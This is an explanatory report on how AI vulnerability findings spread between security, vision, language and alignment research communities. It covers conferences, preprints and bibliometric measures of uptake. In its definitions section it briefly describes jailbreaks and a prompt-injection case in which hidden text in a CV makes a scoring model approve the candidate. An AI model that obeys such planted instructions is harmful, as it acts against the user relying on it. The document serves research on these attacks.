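# How findings about AI vulnerabilities spread between research communities and to developers

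## What counts as an AI vulnerability finding, and where is it published?

AI vulnerability research is the study of how people can make artificial intelligence systems fail. Some attacks require access to a system's training data, while others need only a message typed into a chat window or a sticker on a road sign. Researchers in computer security, computer vision, language processing and multimedia publish such attacks, and each field has its own conferences. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, also have reason to follow the results, as do developers, the companies that train AI models or build products on them.

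Here, a vulnerability finding means a documented and repeatable way to make an AI system fail. It may be a new attack, a demonstration that a published defence does not work, or a measurement of how often known attacks succeed. A diagram in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* lists twelve kinds of attack, including poisoning the training data, copying a model by using its answers, and stealing its prompts. Four terms cover most of the findings whose spread anyone has tracked.

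### Adversarial examples, robustness, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The usual example is a road sign with a few carefully designed stickers that cause an image-recognition model to misread it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) traces the academic study of such inputs against neural networks to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, which found that minor changes to a picture could greatly change a vision model's output. Most later work limited the attacker to changes within a fixed distance ε of the original picture and measured robust accuracy, the share of altered test pictures that the model still classifies correctly.

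Limiting attackers to a budget of tiny changes to a model's input makes results comparable but less realistic. Evtimov and colleagues examined deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make such tiny changes and are free to make larger ones. A developer may therefore have a good reason to ignore a finding that assumes this limit.

Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended on altered, unusual or hostile inputs. For example, a model that still reads the road sign in fog is robust to fog, and one that still reads it with the stickers on is robust to that attack. Research communities define the term differently, so a search for "robustness" returns different kinds of work depending on where one looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including under deliberate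 attack. USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, accepts robustness papers only if they present an adversary who means to affect the system, and it excludes papers that deal only with noise in the data.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. For example, a pupil might jailbreak a homework assistant that refuses to write essays by wording the request so that it writes one anyway. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker applies a transformation *T* to a request *P* that the model *M* would normally refuse, and the model responds with *R* = *M*(*T*(*P*)). A human or automated judge then compares *R* with the original request *P*, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. The jailbreak succeeds if *R* fulfils the original intent, and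 the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

That rate does not measure how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a paired test that covers both conditions. Evaluators give a system plain prompts and then adversarial ones, using the same hazards and grading for both, and report the drop in safety as a "Resilience Gap". The benchmark treats baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as related but separate properties, so a system that scores well on the plain prompts may still do badly under attack.

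In a prompt injection, someone attacks a model's user by hiding instructions in material the model reads. The instructions make the model act against the user's intent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

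Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the "jailbreak" of an agent, a model that acts through software tools, with a user who asks for 20 apples in a shopping cart and gets 10 bananas because an attacker has interfered. The user wanted nothing forbidden, so the case is closer to prompt injection than to the homework example. This loose usage will repeatedly cause problems for anyone who tracks findings by keyword.

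### How a flaw in a model differs from a software bug

An ordinary bug is usually in a specific place in the code, such as a missing input check or a wrong permission setting, and a small change removes it. A trained model has no such line to correct because its behaviour comes from numerical values adjusted during training, and engineers often cannot tell why a particular failure occurred. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fixes. They see little progress on adversarial examples for image classifiers after more than a decade of study.

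David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat whatever arrives through the field as data. A language model can't enforce that separation because it receives instructions and data as a single text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and advises designers to limit what a system can do once an attacker has manipulated it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, nevertheless recorded declining success rates for prompt-injection attacks.

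Replacing a flawed model can be slow, too. Evtimov and colleagues found that other software often depends on a model's outputs following a particular pattern. Some teams had to run old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data, so models with known weaknesses stayed in use during that time.

Researchers disagree about how much AI flaws differ from conventional security flaws. Sinha and colleagues point out that conventional security also has flaws without a general fix, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. Engineers block the known exploits and add layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues want the same institutions to handle AI flaws, while their opponents want separate reporting centres and reward schemes. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), some companies handle AI flaws under their existing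 disclosure policies and others direct them to a different channel.

The dispute affects how to judge whether a finding had an effect. A researcher who finds a software bug can tell the vendor, wait for the patch and then publish, but a flaw in a model may have no patch. A developer can also block one published jailbreak without fixing the weakness behind it. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend recording the class of vulnerability separately from each instance.

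### Who might need the results

Alignment researchers study misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as an AI's tendency to act against what people intend or value, or against their norms. Security research normally assumes an outside attacker, but in alignment research, as Sinha and colleagues observe, the software itself is the adversary. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a broad research agenda that includes specifying a system's purpose, verifying that the system meets it, and assessing the risk of losing control.

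Attack findings matter to alignment research because a jailbreak tests whether trained behaviour holds under pressure. They also matter because alignment methods often use one model to grade or monitor another, and the grader or monitor has the weaknesses of any trained model. However, a model could resist every known jailbreak and still pursue the wrong goal, so alignment researchers need some of these findings much more than others.

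Carlini writes in *Yet another broken defense* that adversarial examples used to be an academic concern because hardly anyone used machine-learning models in practice, but that such models now drive a significant share of the largest companies. Carlini has also broken more than 30 published defences, which gives developers a reason to read attack papers as well as defence papers. Even if a defence stops last year's attacks, there is little evidence that it works until it survives adaptive evaluation, which means testing it with attacks designed against that particular defence. Firms that build on another company's model may also inherit a weakness that they cannot train away.

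### The security conferences

The top four conferences in academic computer security are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Security Delta's *Apply now for ACM CCS 2026* calls them the "Big Four" and reports that the acceptance rate at CCS is often around 15–20%.

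Reviewers at security conferences look for a credible attacker. USENIX requires a threat model that states who the attacker is, which parts of the system the attack touches, and how general and practical the attack is. ACM CCS, in its *Call for Papers*, asks for real-world relevance and an introduction that a general security researcher can follow. The NDSS Symposium may reject without review any paper whose main contribution is in AI or machine learning. ACM ASIACCS, an Asian conference related to CCS, discourages submissions that focus primarily on machine learning in its own *Call for Papers*. A paper that explains why a model fails but says little about who would exploit the failure will probably be published elsewhere.

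The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system to disclose it by the deadline for answering reviewers, barring exceptional cases. Reviewers may count a failure to disclose against the paper. The symposium, like USENIX Security and NDSS, also solicits systematization papers, which organize a field's results under one scheme.

### Vision, language, multimedia and machine learning

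Computer vision research is published at CVPR, which is held every year, and at ICCV and ECCV, which are held in alternate years. CVPR lists adversarial attack and defence as a topic. In its 2025 guidelines, it encouraged reviewers to embrace novel ideas even if they had not been tested on many datasets, and told them not to reject a paper solely for failing to beat the best existing score. For 2026, CVPR asked for technically sound papers that would interest its attendees, and added a Findings Track for solid work whose novelty is more incremental.

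The language conferences ACL and EMNLP share a reviewing system in which reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from how exciting they find it. Both also publish a Findings series, and papers typically reach the conference about half a year after submission. ACM Multimedia takes submissions in spring, holds its conference each autumn, and favours work that combines several media, such as attacks that pair an image with text.

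NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR take papers from all of machine learning. Reviewers look for originality, significance, clarity and technical quality, and an attack paper does well if it shows something general about how models learn. Decisions usually take three to four months. ICLR is the most open of the three because it posts submissions and their reviews online while reviewing is under way.

The calendars of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS, USENIX and CVPR show how long researchers may have to wait to present a finding.

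| Conference | Papers due | Conference opens | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026 | 5 June or 13 November 2025 | 18 May 2026 | about 11½ or 6 |
| ACM CCS 2026 | 14 January or 29 April 2026 | 15 November 2026 | about 10 or 6½ |
| USENIX Security 2027 | 25 August 2026 or 26 January 2027 | 11 August 2027 | about 11½ or 6½ |
| CVPR 2026 | 13 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 | about 6½ |

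Papers can come out sooner than the table suggests. IEEE S&P publishes an accepted paper as soon as the authors deliver the final version, which is due within a month of acceptance. USENIX puts first-round papers online after the final-version deadline in January, unless the authors ask it to wait until August. NDSS plans to give its decisions for 2027 within about twelve weeks of submission. At CVPR, about fifteen weeks passed between the abstract deadline and the decision, according to the dates in the listing *Conference Information*.

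### Preprints, forums and company reports

Many findings are public well before any of these dates because their authors post a preprint on arXiv, an open archive of research papers. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarly work, but they do not review its results. Papers usually appear within days. USENIX and IEEE S&P allow preprints during review. NDSS allows but does not encourage them, and asks authors not to advertise their results broadly during that time. Conference publication therefore often affects who notices a finding and how much they trust it more than it affects when they can first read it.

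Much alignment work is published entirely outside conferences, on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and personal blogs, and in reports from AI companies. An author can publish a forum post as soon as it is finished, and readers criticize it afterwards through comments and votes. Those readers tend to reward arguments about what a result implies for more capable future systems, which few security reviewers would ask for. Companies publish on their own schedule, most regularly in system cards, where a developer reports how it tested a model before release and chooses which attacks to include.

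### Four levels of uptake

Together, these outlets publish far more than anyone can read. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) count nearly 50,000 papers on language model safety within two years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, or close to 70 a day. Publication is therefore weak evidence that a finding has reached anybody. The evidence has to come from uptake, meaning any sign that someone else cited the finding, used it, tested for it or acted on it.

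Uptake has four levels.

1. **Citation.** Another work refers to the finding. This is the easiest level to count and the weakest evidence, since authors can cite a paper in a list of twenty without having read it closely.
2. **Use.** Another team runs the attack, builds on the method or reuses the data. Someone has now understood the finding well enough to work with it.
3. **Testing.** A developer checks its own model or product against the attack. Outsiders usually learn of this only if the developer reports it, for instance in a system card.
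4. **Change.** A product or policy changes because of the finding. The word "because" makes this level hard to establish, as a company may alter a model for several reasons at once and explain none of them.

A finding doesn't have to pass through these levels in order. A developer may change a product in response to a private report before any paper cites the finding. An attack with hundreds of citations may never appear in a developer's tests.

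## How can the spread of a finding be measured?

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications. It relies mainly on reference lists, because references are public, have dates, and link the paper that uses an idea to the paper that supplied it. Counting references gives good evidence of citation, the first of the four levels of uptake, and some evidence of use. It gives almost no evidence of whether a developer tested for an attack or changed a product. Other measures use author lists to show who collaborates with whom.

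### Links between papers

Let *c*ᵢⱼ equal 1 if paper *i* cites paper *j*, and 0 if it does not. Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019), in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, use this notation to define three links between two papers:

- Direct citation is max(*c*ᵢⱼ, *c*ⱼᵢ), which equals 1 if either paper cites the other.
- Bibliographic coupling is Σₖ *c*ᵢₖ*c*ⱼₖ, the number of references that the two papers share.
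- Co-citation is Σₖ *c*ₖᵢ*c*ₖⱼ, the number of other papers that cite both.

If an alignment paper and a multimedia paper on image-based jailbreaks share five references but do not cite each other, their coupling is 5 and their direct citation is 0. The two teams have read some of the same literature but may have missed each other's work, so coupling is a good way to find places where a finding could have spread but did not. If a survey later cites both papers, their co-citation rises to 1. This shows that the survey's writers knew of both papers, but not whether the original teams knew of each other's work. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out that co-citation also leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet, which limits its use in a field as young as jailbreak research.

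Only direct citation is itself a sign of uptake, but the formula above discards its direction. A study of spread has to record *c*ᵢⱼ and *c*ⱼᵢ separately.

All three links can also be used to sort papers into communities, but bibliometricians disagree about which works best. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, tested how well each method grouped together the references of papers that had at least 100 references, and direct citation did best. Waltman and colleagues instead judged the groupings by text similarity, in cell biology, condensed matter physics and economics. Bibliographic coupling did better than plain direct citation, but a version of direct citation that also drew on papers outside the set did as well as coupling or slightly better. The size of the collection may explain part of the disagreement, since *Granularity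 of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) suggests coupling for small and medium collections and direct citation for large ones. None of these tests used AI security papers, so it would be prudent to try two methods and see whether they produce the same communities.

Findings also travel indirectly. An alignment researcher may learn of an attack from a survey and cite only the survey. Franceschet and Colavizza (2020), in *Quantifying the higher-order influence of scientific publications*, count such chains by defining the dependence of paper *i* on an earlier paper *j* as the average dependence of *i*'s references on *j*:

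*P*ᵢⱼ = (1/*d*ᵢ) Σₖ *c*ᵢₖ*P*ₖⱼ

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of references in paper *i*, and a paper's dependence on itself is 1. If an alignment paper has four references, including a survey, and the survey has 50 references, including the attack paper, then the alignment paper's dependence on the attack paper is 1/4 × 1/50 = 0.005, provided no other chain connects them. Across 17.9 million publications from 2000 to 2016, chains of two or more steps carried 42% of the total flow between disciplines. Counting only direct citations therefore understates influence, though counting chains can overstate it, because the researcher at the end of a chain may never have heard of the paper at the start.

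### Citation flow and what to compare it with

Citation flow is the number of references from papers in one community to papers in another. The raw number is hard to interpret because, as *The Concept of Decentralization Through Time and Disciplines* (2022) notes, it depends on the size and age of each field and on how many references its authors usually include. Researchers therefore compare the observed flow with an expected one, and the result can depend on how they define the expected flow.

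In an invented example, alignment papers make 1,000 references to jailbreak papers, 40 of them to papers from multimedia venues. Those venues published 10% of all jailbreak papers, so they would be expected to receive 100 of the references if alignment researchers cited without regard to venue. The observed number is 0.4 times the expected number, which looks like serious neglect.

Now suppose that multimedia papers draw only 5% of the citations that jailbreak papers get from everyone. Franceschet and Colavizza calculate the expected flow from community *i* to community *j* as

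*E*ᵢⱼ = (all references made by *i* × all references received by *j*) / all references

If all communities together make 20,000 references to jailbreak papers and 1,000 of them go to multimedia papers, the expected number is 1,000 × 1,000 / 20,000 = 50, and the ratio rises to 0.8.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Multimedia share | Expected | Observed | Ratio | (Observed − expected) / √expected |
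|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jailbreak papers published | 10% | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | −6.0 |
| Share of citations from everyone | 5% | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | −1.4 |

Of the 60 references that seemed to be missing, 50 are missing because researchers in general cite multimedia papers less, so most of the apparent neglect is not particular to alignment researchers. A finding that everybody overlooks has still not spread, so the first baseline is right for testing whether multimedia findings reach readers at all, and the second for testing whether alignment researchers overlook these findings more than others do.

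Even the second baseline can be too high, because "everyone" includes multimedia researchers citing their own colleagues. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 fields and found that each field's strongest citer, relative to the average, was the field itself. If removing multimedia researchers from the example cut the 5% to 4%, the expected number would be 40 and the apparent neglect would disappear.

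Wahle and colleagues used another baseline to measure which fields influence research on language processing. For each field, they took its share of the citations in about 77,000 language-processing papers and subtracted the average share it received from all 23 fields. Psychology was the third most cited field outside computer science in these papers, but it scored −5.0 percentage points because other fields cite it much more. The average gives every field equal weight, regardless of size.

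They also measured how citations were spread across fields with a diversity index, 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is each field's share of the citations. The index is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. For language processing, it fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. A similar index could show whether alignment papers cite a narrowing range of venues, but not which ones they had stopped citing.

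The last column of the table is a rough test of whether a gap could be due to chance. *The Concept of Decentralization Through Time and Disciplines* counts a flow as significant once a similar score passes 1, which is lenient. References also cluster, since one author may cite ten papers from the same venue. *Towards indicating interdisciplinarity* (2022) deals with this by separating breadth, the share of papers that cite the other field at all, from intensity, the share of those papers' references that go to it. If the 1,000 references come from 100 alignment papers with ten each, the 40 multimedia references could come from 40 papers citing one each (breadth 40%, intensity 10%) or from four papers citing nothing else (breadth 4%, intensity 100%). The flow is the same in both cases, but in the second, 96 of the papers cite no multimedia research.

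### How long a finding takes

Citation lag is the time between a finding's publication and its citation by someone else. *Finding knowledge paths among scientific disciplines* (2013) reports that topics in research on kinesin, a protein that carries material inside cells, took 4.0 to 15.5 years to spread across disciplines. According to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026), preprints have cut the time ideas take to spread in AI to months.

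When findings spread that quickly, the choice of starting date matters a great deal. Lags measured from the conference, months after the preprint, can be negative. Franceschet and Colavizza discarded 444,436 citations in which the citing paper was as old as the cited one or older. Their calculation required this rule, but applying it to AI papers dated by conference would remove some of the fastest uptake.

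Recent papers have also had less time to be cited. Dividing a paper's citations by its age corrects for this, and the result, called citation density, can be a rough sign of how widely researchers have adopted a benchmark. A fairer way to compare communities is to give every paper the same window, such as 12 months from its first appearance, and report the share that the other community cited in that time. This share takes into account findings that never spread, which an average lag leaves out.

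### Co-authorship, homophily and shortest paths

In a co-authorship network, each point is a researcher and each link joins two people who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used such a network in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, and found that it was wide.

Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. A high share is less impressive than it looks, because some links fall inside a group by chance. In another invented example, security researchers hold 60% of the links in a network and alignment researchers 40%, counting each link once at each end. If people chose co-authors at random, the share of links within a group would be 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Suppose the observed share is 0.80. The excess over chance, as a fraction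 of the largest excess possible, is

(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

The general formula comes from Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*:

*r* = (Σ*e*ᵢᵢ − Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ) / (1 − Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢᵢ is the share of links inside group *i*, while *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the shares of link ends that belong to it. A value of 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation. The shares are of link ends, not people, so a small group of frequent collaborators can have a large share.

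The coefficient can be misleading when one group is much smaller than the other. In *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, Karimi and Oliveira (2022) simulated networks in which the preference for one's own group stayed at 0.8. As the minority shrank, *r* fell from 0.6 towards 0. They propose dividing each share of links by the sizes of the groups involved. On the coding platform GitHub, where women were 6% of the network, this correction raised the coefficient from 0.04 to about 0.15. Alignment researchers are far fewer than computer vision or security researchers, so a coefficient near 0 would not prove that they mix freely. Both the original and corrected coefficients can also be 0 when the minority favours links within its own group and the majority favours links to the minority, which is a reason to report each group separately.

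Shortest paths measure distance. A security researcher and an alignment researcher with a co-author in common are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller compare the average path between groups with the average path within them:

Δ = path(safety, ethics) − ½ [path(safety, safety) + path(ethics, ethics)]

Researchers also calculate what share of the paths between groups runs through the best-connected authors. If that share is high, contact between the groups depends on a few bridge authors, whose papers link groups that otherwise have few links. A short path shows only that news could travel along it.

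To see whether such patterns exceed chance, researchers compare the network with a null model, a randomised version of it. Roytburg and Miller used two. One keeps every link but shuffles the group labels, which tests whether group membership is related to who works with whom. The other keeps each author's number of links but randomises the partners, which tests whether a few prolific authors alone could produce the pattern. They ran each 1,000 times and took the share of random networks with a higher value than the real one as the *p*-value. Long author lists also require caution here, because a paper with 20 authors creates 190 links at once, so a network of thousands of links may rest on far fewer independent decisions.

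### Why two teams preferred co-authorship, and what it hides

Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship because it most directly shows collaboration and full engagement with another person's research. They considered citations noisy and an imperfect sign of what authors had taken in. A group of social-science doctoral students also used co-authorship when they mapped 200 hand-picked AI safety papers. They could not find a convincing way to weight citations by age in a field where work circulates as posts and preprints, and they thought citations more ambiguous than shared bylines. They were also more interested in collaboration than in influence.

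Those are good reasons for a study of collaboration, but the choice leaves out reading, the most common way findings spread. An alignment researcher who reproduces an attack from a USENIX paper without contacting its authors adds no link to the network. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this and say their result measures social and institutional separation, which does not rule out an exchange of ideas. They also dropped authors with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 of 20,690 authors. Some of those they removed may have been visitors from another field, who carry findings between fields.

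| Measure | Citation | Use | Testing or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | Shows it | Only after sorting by purpose | Only if a developer publishes and cites its reasons |
| Co-citation | Shows that third parties cited both papers | No evidence | No evidence |
| Bibliographic coupling | Shows shared references only | A hint, if the shared references are methods or data | No evidence |
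| Citation lag | Shows how fast it came | Shows speed, if limited to citations that mark use | No evidence |
| Co-authorship link | No evidence | A hint, if the discoverer of an attack joins the new work | A hint, if a co-author works for a developer |
| Homophily and shortest paths | Show opportunity for contact only | No evidence | No evidence |

### What a citation is worth

*What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) describes two long-standing theories of why scientists cite: to credit work that helped them (the normative theory), or to persuade readers and defend their claims (the social-constructivist theory). The review covers 41 studies from 2006 to 2018. It finds that scientists cite for both kinds of reasons and that only a small percentage of citations mark an important influence.

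Researchers know best what influenced their own papers. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references in papers they had written. The respondents rated 54% of the references as having had minor or very minor influence on their research choices. A typical "minor" reference had added a sentence or so to the discussion. If AI papers are similar, only about 18 of the 40 multimedia references in the invented example would indicate at least moderate influence.

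Citations of little-cited papers are also more likely to be passing ones. The estimated probability of major influence was 6.2% for a reference with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Researchers found highly cited papers earlier in a project and read them more closely. In an experiment within the survey, some respondents saw a reference's citation count before rating it, and low counts made them rate the work lower. An obscure attack paper may therefore have even less influence than its few citations suggest.

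There is still a case for using citations, because they are the only record of influence that covers whole fields. Wahle and colleagues accept that not all citations are equal, but argue that totals are still informative because if one field's share of citations to another rises markedly compared with other fields' shares, its influence has probably grown. This works best when passing citations are about equally common in the groups being compared. The findings on fame give some reason to doubt that they are, though the survey sampled papers published in 2015, mostly in 15 fields, and AI authors may cite differently. Citation flow is good evidence that two communities are in contact, but weak evidence that a particular finding changed anyone's work.

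### Building a study of attack findings

A study of how attack findings spread could proceed in five steps.

1. Choose the corpus, the collection of papers to analyse. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 venues. They kept those that matched one of 216 keywords and then had a language model judge relevance, which left 6,442. Their venues included none of the four main security conferences and no vision or multimedia conference, so a study of attacks would have to add them. Keywords also miss papers that use other words. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched groups of papers connected by citations instead. They kept a group if at least 5% of its papers matched a keyword and a reading of samples confirmed the subject, and ended with eight groups and 15,197 papers. An update to the underlying map dissolved those groups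 before the report came out, which is a good reason to save the list of papers itself.

2. Label venues and communities. *Quantifying gendered citation imbalance in computer science conferences* (2024) found that conference names in the open database OpenAlex were often missing or ambiguous, and took them from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. Communities are harder. Roytburg and Miller divided each paper's safety keywords by all its safety and ethics keywords, and called anything between 0 and 1 mixed. The classifier that Wahle and colleagues relied on for fields was 86% accurate. A paper with several labels needs a counting rule as well: Wahle and colleagues counted a whole citation for each field, while *The evolution of knowledge within and across fields in modern physics* (2020) splits a citation into fractions that add up to 1. The labels should not come from citations, since groups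 formed that way will seem to cite themselves a great deal. Waltman and colleagues give the general rule, which is to check a citation-based grouping against something independent, such as the text.

3. Merge preprints with published versions. Otherwise one finding counts twice and its citations are divided between two records. Huang matched conference submissions to database records by similarity of title, allowing two years' difference in date. Roytburg and Miller avoided the problem by leaving preprints out, partly because of double counting and partly because preprints have not passed peer review. For a study of spread, it would be better to keep one record with the preprint's date and the published version's venue.

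4. Sort citations by purpose. Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MasterSet*, label references in three ways: whether the cited work supplied an experimental baseline, dataset or core method, how relevant it is on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the paper mentions it at least three times. References of the first kind come close to the second level of uptake, use. A language model did the labelling, and six researchers checked a sample of 510 references. The model agreed with them on 82% of the yes-or-no labels. That is less than it sounds, because three quarters of the references in the collection are negatives, and a judge that always answered no would score about 75% on a sample with that mix. Agreement on relevance was weaker, at 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers agreed only moderately among themselves, so some of the difficulty lies in the question.

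5. Choose the baseline before looking at the results, and report more than one. Comparisons should match papers by year, because an attack from 2023 has had longer to attract citations than one from 2026. Shuffling the labels of whole papers, and not of single references, keeps each reference list together and avoids overconfidence.

### How much the database matters

In *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Singh and Gupta (2026) analysed publications from 2021 to 2025 in Scopus and Web of Science, two databases made up largely of peer-reviewed literature. They found 410 publications, none from 2021, and the number grew steeply after 2023. Jailbreaks and other adversarial attacks were the central topic, while data leakage was a smaller specialism. The analysis relied mainly on keywords and themes, which show what researchers write about but not whose work they read.

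Toner and Acharya found eight groups of safety papers that together hold about 37 times as many papers as the set of 410. They used a collection that merges Web of Science with arXiv and four other sources. Their groups also cover older work on many kinds of machine learning, including interpretability and robot training, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the choice of database. Still, the 410 papers seem unlikely to include most of what researchers have published on the subject, because so much of it appears first as preprints.

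Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, indexes arXiv directly, which is why Huang preferred it to OpenAlex. It covers accepted papers better than rejected ones. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) matched 99.3% of 60,406 accepted papers from seven AI conferences to its records. Huang matched only 77.1% of all 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, including rejected ones. Most of the missing papers were rejected submissions never posted to arXiv. Ratul and colleagues warn that Semantic Scholar gives inconsistent paper counts and may confuse preprints with final versions. They instead collected 153,373 papers from the official sites of 15 venues, but none of these venues covers security or multimedia.

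Databases also differ in which references they keep. *OpenAlex* (2025), an assessment of the OpenAlex database, reports that in a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications, OpenAlex held 586 million references, Web of Science 725 million and Scopus 727 million. OpenAlex drops references to documents it does not index, while the other two keep them as secondary entries. In one record, OpenAlex kept only five of an article's nine references.

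### What no database records

Forum posts are the largest gap in the citation data for alignment research. When an alignment paper cites a post that OpenAlex does not index, the data omit both that reference and the post's own links to attack papers. A citation study would therefore underestimate how much attention alignment researchers pay to attack research. Researchers could collect the posts and count their links as references, but posts would need a separate baseline because no reviewer asks forum authors to add citations.

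Private reports leave even fewer public traces. If a company blocks a jailbreak after such a report and neither side publishes an account, the finding appears not to have spread.

Publication databases capture only part of companies' research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. The OpenAlex database was incomplete, so the researchers added work from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not collect papers from Meta's site by hand, and expected to underestimate corporate research as a result. They also excluded system cards. Even a complete collection of cards would not be enough to trace how findings reach developers, because a card can name a type of attack without citing the paper it came from.

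## How separate are the research communities?

Several teams have measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research. The separation between alignment research and computer security, vision or multimedia has been studied much less. In the safety and ethics studies, "AI safety" broadly means technical work on making advanced AI systems reliable and keeping them to their designers' intentions. It includes alignment research and, under some definitions, much of the research on attacks. AI ethics deals with effects on people and society, such as bias, privacy and accountability. These studies are still useful here because they show how communities can share conferences and remain separate, and how much the measured separation depends on the method.

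### Who writes papers with whom

In Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network, 83.1% of links join two safety authors or two ethics authors. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% are to another safety author. The equivalent share for ethics is 68.2%. The network comes from 6,442 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues. Four cover AI and machine learning in general (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI), and five cover language processing. The others are AIES and FAccT, the two main ethics conferences, and SaTML, a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

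These percentages imply that for each link between the two groups, there are about 2.77 links within safety (2.77 / 3.77 = 0.735) and 2.14 within ethics (2.14 / 3.14 = 0.682). Links within a group then make up (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831 of the total, which matches the published figure. Random mixing would give about 0.51, so Newman's coefficient for the network is about 0.66.

The exact match rules out links to a third group. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51%, have mixed records, meaning that their papers contain both safety and ethics keywords. The calculation must have included these people. Co-authors share the keywords of their joint paper, so an author with a pure safety record can never have a co-author with a pure ethics record. Without the mixed authors, no link would connect the two sides and homophily would be 100%. The calculation most likely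 assigned each mixed author to the side where most of their keywords fell.

If authors are classified by where most of their papers fall, someone with six safety papers and four ethics papers counts as a safety author, and the 83.1% doesn't reflect that 51% of the people in the network have used both vocabularies. Only 609 of the papers (9.5%) mix the two. Researchers are therefore much more likely to use both over a career than in a single paper, although part of the 51% arises because each extra paper gives an author another chance to use a keyword from the other side.

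Labelling authors by their joint papers also automatically raises measured homophily, because co-authors get the same keywords from those papers. A stricter test would compare each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote separately.

### Comparison with random networks

The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the group labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so well-connected authors are on most of the paths between any two groups in this network. Only the remaining 5.1 points, a statistically significant difference, are specific to safety and ethics.

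Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors to see how much contact between the fields depends on them. Without the top 100, the share of cross-group paths that runs through the top 1% drops from 58.0% to zero. They describe this as extreme fragility, but the share also drops to zero in both of their random networks, so the result is weak evidence about the divide. The change in homophily is better evidence. It rises from 83.1% to 90.7% when 400 authors are removed, which suggests that prolific authors supply more than their share of the links between the fields.

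The divide is smaller when measured by the distance between researchers. About 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher connect within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The table gives the share of pairs that connect within three, five and seven steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
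| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Cross-group pairs are less likely to connect than the average within-group pair, but only because safety researchers are so well connected to each other. By seven steps, the difference is one percentage point and no longer significant. Ethics researchers look more scattered than closed off, and news from safety research would not have to travel much further to reach them than news from their own field.

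### Who discusses the other field

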